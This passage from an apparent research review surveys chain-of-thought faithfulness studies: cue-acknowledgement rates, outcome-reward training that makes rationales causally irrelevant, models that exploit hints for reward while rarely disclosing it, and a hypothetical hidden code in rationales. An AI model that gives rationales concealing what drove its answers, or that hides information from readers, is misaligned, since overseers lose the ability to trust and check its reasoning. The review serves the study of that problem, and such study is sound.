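Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each rationale acknowledged relying on the cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young attributes the large difference from the earlier 39% to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

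How researchers classify the rationales also matters. Young's other classifier searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| "A Stanford professor believes" | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
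| Answer expected by the automated grader | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor cue probably arises because a model can mention the cue without stating that it relied on it. For example, a model could write that a professor favours option B and that it will check for itself, then produce an argument for B. The keyword search would count this as acknowledgement, but a judge looking for stated reliance might not.

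Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the cue, in which case the rationale has no influence to acknowledge. Each cue appeared in 5,976 runs, and the claim about a previous answer switched only 11% of them. A sixth cue, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, switched 186 answers, or 3%. If any change to the prompt produced about that many switches by chance, they would make up over a quarter of the 650 cases for the previous-answer cue.

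Young also found that cues appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses, and suggested that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one answer, so many final responses may have contained little else.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. They argue that any explanation leaves things out, and that a rationale may accurately report some of the reasoning while omitting the cue. They tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and the cue test labelled at least 80% of the relevant rationales unfaithful in every setting. Replacing these rationales with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the rationale had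 affected the answer without mentioning the cue.

Another test made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and then answer without a rationale. For at least half of the rationales tested on Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer. The model was evidently using facts stated in those rationales even when it did not write them down. Cutting or corrupting the text would not reveal this evidence of faithfulness.

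When Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly with the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that rationales are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a 13% chance of a mention in each rationale would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16, and a user who reads only one rationale would usually see no mention of the professor. Extra samples made little difference for metadata and visual markers.

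Their causal analysis found that a cue can influence an answer through a rationale that never mentions the cue. For example, a hint that pears sink might lead a model to write that pears are heavy, which might then lead it to answer "yes". The rationale would have contributed to the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model discussed weight. The earlier rationale about sunglasses and purses could likewise omit the influence of the word "woman".

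Models can also fail to report something that certainly influenced their outputs. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the outputs, but the models rarely mentioned them in their explanations. For the most blatantly inappropriate insertions, Qwen3-235B disclosed the influence 17.9% of the time.

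### What happens during training

Researchers have rarely run these tests on a model before and after STaR, likelihood rewards or Quiet-STaR. Two earlier results offer indirect evidence. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-probability rewards nearly eliminated rationales for long answers, and the final stage of Fast Quiet-STaR kept most of the gain without generating any thoughts. In both cases, the trained model could do well without a rationale, but neither experiment tested whether its answers depended on the rationales it did write.

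The mixing head's weight in *Quiet-STaR* partly measures how much a prediction depends on the thought. A weight of zero means the thought has no effect on the next word, but a high weight does not show that the prediction relied on the thought.

The closest direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and matrix operations. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1. When the score can only be 0 or 1, this training maximises expected accuracy, the objective that STaR approximates.

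They measured dependence by cutting the rationale after every token. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer after the first k of T tokens. The causal importance of the rationale is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is zero.

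Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a rationale contains enough information to point to an answer. They delete explicit mentions of the answer, then ask GPT-4o-mini to answer from the remaining rationale, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. A match doesn't require the answer to be correct or the rationale to include every step.

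Training improved accuracy overall, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where the model's answer was mostly determined before it wrote the rationale. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with low CIR and SR, direct training did better by an average of 5.3 percentage points. On tasks where either measure stayed high, training with reasoning did better by 18 points. These comparisons support the earlier argument about the direct path. When a model can learn to answer a kind of question directly, rewarding correct answers can improve its accuracy while the rationale contributes nothing to the answer.

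Training also tended to preserve how much answers depended on rationales at the start. The correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. In geometry, the model wrote out slopes, equations and intersections and then used them. In matrix manipulation, its rationales often shrank to vague plans while its accuracy improved.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar tendency in models that take both images and text. Reinforcement learning on accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful during training, even without misleading captions.

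A comparison of finished models gives more favourable results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the rationales of 16 models and found that OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depended on their steps more than most others. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in size, data and other training. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, and the paper inferred the method from the model's behaviour, so Grok-4's low dependence on its steps cannot be used as evidence about the effect of training.

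Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that outcome-based reinforcement learning modestly improved models' acknowledgement of cues at first, but progress then stalled. They also found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

An answer-only reward does not encourage a model to disclose how it reached its answer. In one of the training tasks in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), an arithmetic question includes a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time. A model that always copies the guess earns an average reward of 0.75, whether its rationale mentions the professor or presents a calculation it did not use. If the model cannot do the arithmetic reliably, training will favour copying the guess but not disclosing it.

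### Rewarding dependence

Developers can reward dependence directly or start from better rationales. Yu and colleagues tried both. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. The values below are approximate averages at the end of training.

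| Worked explanations | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Part of that gain probably came from learning how to solve the tasks, so it does not show that greater dependence itself improves accuracy. But the result suggests that learning from answers alone has a limit, since on these tasks it did not lead the model to develop rationales it relied on, while a few dozen written examples did.

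The alternative needs no written examples. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either one usually improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its rationale, but the gains remained after the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question.

CIR would be a poor reward without a check on the rationale's content. Suppose a rationale raises the probability of the model's answer from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability rises steadily with each step, CIR is about 0.13. If the first 90% of the text has no effect and the next line names the answer, CIR is about 0.33, so the less informative rationale scores higher. SR would usually be low for that rationale, because deleting the answer leaves nothing useful. SR also rose when Yu and colleagues rewarded CIR, which suggests that their model did not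 take this shortcut.

Other attempts to reward faithfulness have had more trouble. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewards reasoning that other models can follow. When this reward was combined with one for correctness on Qwen3-14B, faithfulness improved more slowly than with the faithfulness reward alone, and correctness stagnated. In the experiments on image-and-text models, training collapsed onto shortcuts when correct answers earned credit only if their rationales were consistent. A reward for faithfulness seems to work only if the model already writes some faithful rationales and the scoring method can recognise them.

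### Hiding the question

Changing how the model produces its answer can guarantee that the answer depends to some extent on the rationale. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), splitting a question into subquestions made models much more likely to change their answers when researchers corrupted the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues (2023) went further, as Young describes, by having a model translate the question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. The answer is certain to follow from the program, but the program can still be spurious, like the one that found the right venue by subtracting a year. Many questions also can't be usefully translated into code.

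Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, keep the rationale in ordinary language and remove the question before the model answers. "Markovian" means that the next prediction depends only on the current state, which here is the rationale. The marginal likelihood becomes

$$p_M(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z)$$

The second factor does not include the question x. If the model gives the correct answer the same probability after every rationale for every question, it cannot adapt its answers to the questions.

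In the pear example, "A pear is less dense than water, so it floats" is no longer quite enough, because a reader who cannot see the question doesn't know whether it asked if the pear sinks or floats. The rationale has to say something like "so no, it would not sink". The remark about autumn would also score lower than before, because the model can no longer use the question to narrow the answer to yes or no.

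The reward for a rationale is

$$r(z) = \log p(y \mid z) - \log p_0(y \mid z_0)$$

where p₀ is the original model and z₀ is a rationale it wrote for the same question. As in RLP, the second term cancels when training subtracts the average reward for the question. The model also trains on the answer itself. A KL penalty discourages drift from the original model, and each rationale has a maximum length.

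Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, and also trained a second version that could see the question when it answered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Maximum rationale (tokens) | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
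| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 points on MMLU. A short rationale may not include everything that matters in a long exam question and its options.

The scores before training understate what the model could do. It scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the earlier LaTRO experiments measured 76.8% on GSM8K for a model of the same name. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to meet the length limit and follow the required format.

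The method also did not work on every task. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the long sums.

### What damaged rationales show

Viteri and colleagues tested how much answers depend on rationales by deleting tokens from the rationales, replacing characters or digits, and cutting text from either end. Averaged over all types and amounts of damage, the version with the question hidden lost more accuracy than the version with the question visible, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

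These differences are partly built into the comparison. If the whole rationale is removed, the model that cannot see the question has nothing to work from, so it will normally do worse than the model that can. This confirms that hiding the question makes the answer depend on the rationale, but it does not show that training produced better rationales. A fairer test of the rationales would take the model trained with the question visible and hide the question when it answers.

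The sums are a more informative test. The version that could see the question lost 1.5 points more accuracy than the other, and replacing 20% of the rationale's characters made both versions lose about half of their correct answers. Even when it could see the question, the model could not add 15 numbers without its written working. This fits the earlier argument that some long calculations have to pass through the text.

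Viteri and colleagues also trained the model on Wikipedia. It read 200 tokens of an article, wrote up to 50 tokens of its own, and predicted the article's next 100 tokens from only the tokens it had written. Damaging the rationale again worsened predictions more when the original text was hidden, by 0.24 nats at the lightest level of damage and 0.98 nats when the damage was complete. However, the version that could see the original text predicted less well overall, despite having strictly more information. Its training probably fell short of what was possible, which makes it a weak comparison.

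### What the bottleneck secures

If the question is hidden when the model produces its answer, any information about the question that the model uses must come from the rationale. The model therefore cannot write a rationale, ignore it and answer from the question.

Hiding the question does not ensure that the rationale conveys information through its ordinary meaning. The first-word code described earlier would still work, and it would help more here because the question is hidden. Telling the model which of two equally likely answers is right can raise the answer's log-likelihood by up to 0.69 nats, while a penalty coefficient of 0.1 would reduce the reward for using the code by only about 0.07 nats, if we ignore the rescaling of rewards. However, plain words such as "so no" convey the same information, and the model can already use them to predict the answer.

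Viteri and colleagues tested whether the rationales hid the answer in a private code by giving them to other models. As training on GSM8K progressed, Llama's rationales also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. A model as small as GPT-2 would be unlikely to decode a private code, so these gains are good evidence that the answer was in readable text.

Another model's success at predicting the answer from a rationale is weaker evidence about the steps when the rationale states the answer. One of the trained model's rationales adds 15 numbers one at a time and then states "The answer is 761", which is correct. A model such as GPT-2 could predict 761 from that statement without following the additions. Removing the final answer before passing the text to another model, as Yu and colleagues do for SR, would show how much the steps contribute.

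The effects of cutting text raise a similar doubt about ARC-Challenge. Cutting from the start of the rationale lowered the hidden-question version's score by 43.9 points more than the other version's, while cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. One possible reason is that these short rationales named the chosen option near the beginning and justified it afterwards. They might instead have started by restating the facts of the question, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

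The bottleneck lies between the finished rationale and the answer, so the model still has access to the question at every token while it writes the rationale. It could work out or guess the answer as it reads the question, then write an argument that leads to that answer. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the KL penalty and the length limit make it unlikely. They claim only that the rationale is sufficient for the answer, not that it reflects the model's internal computation.
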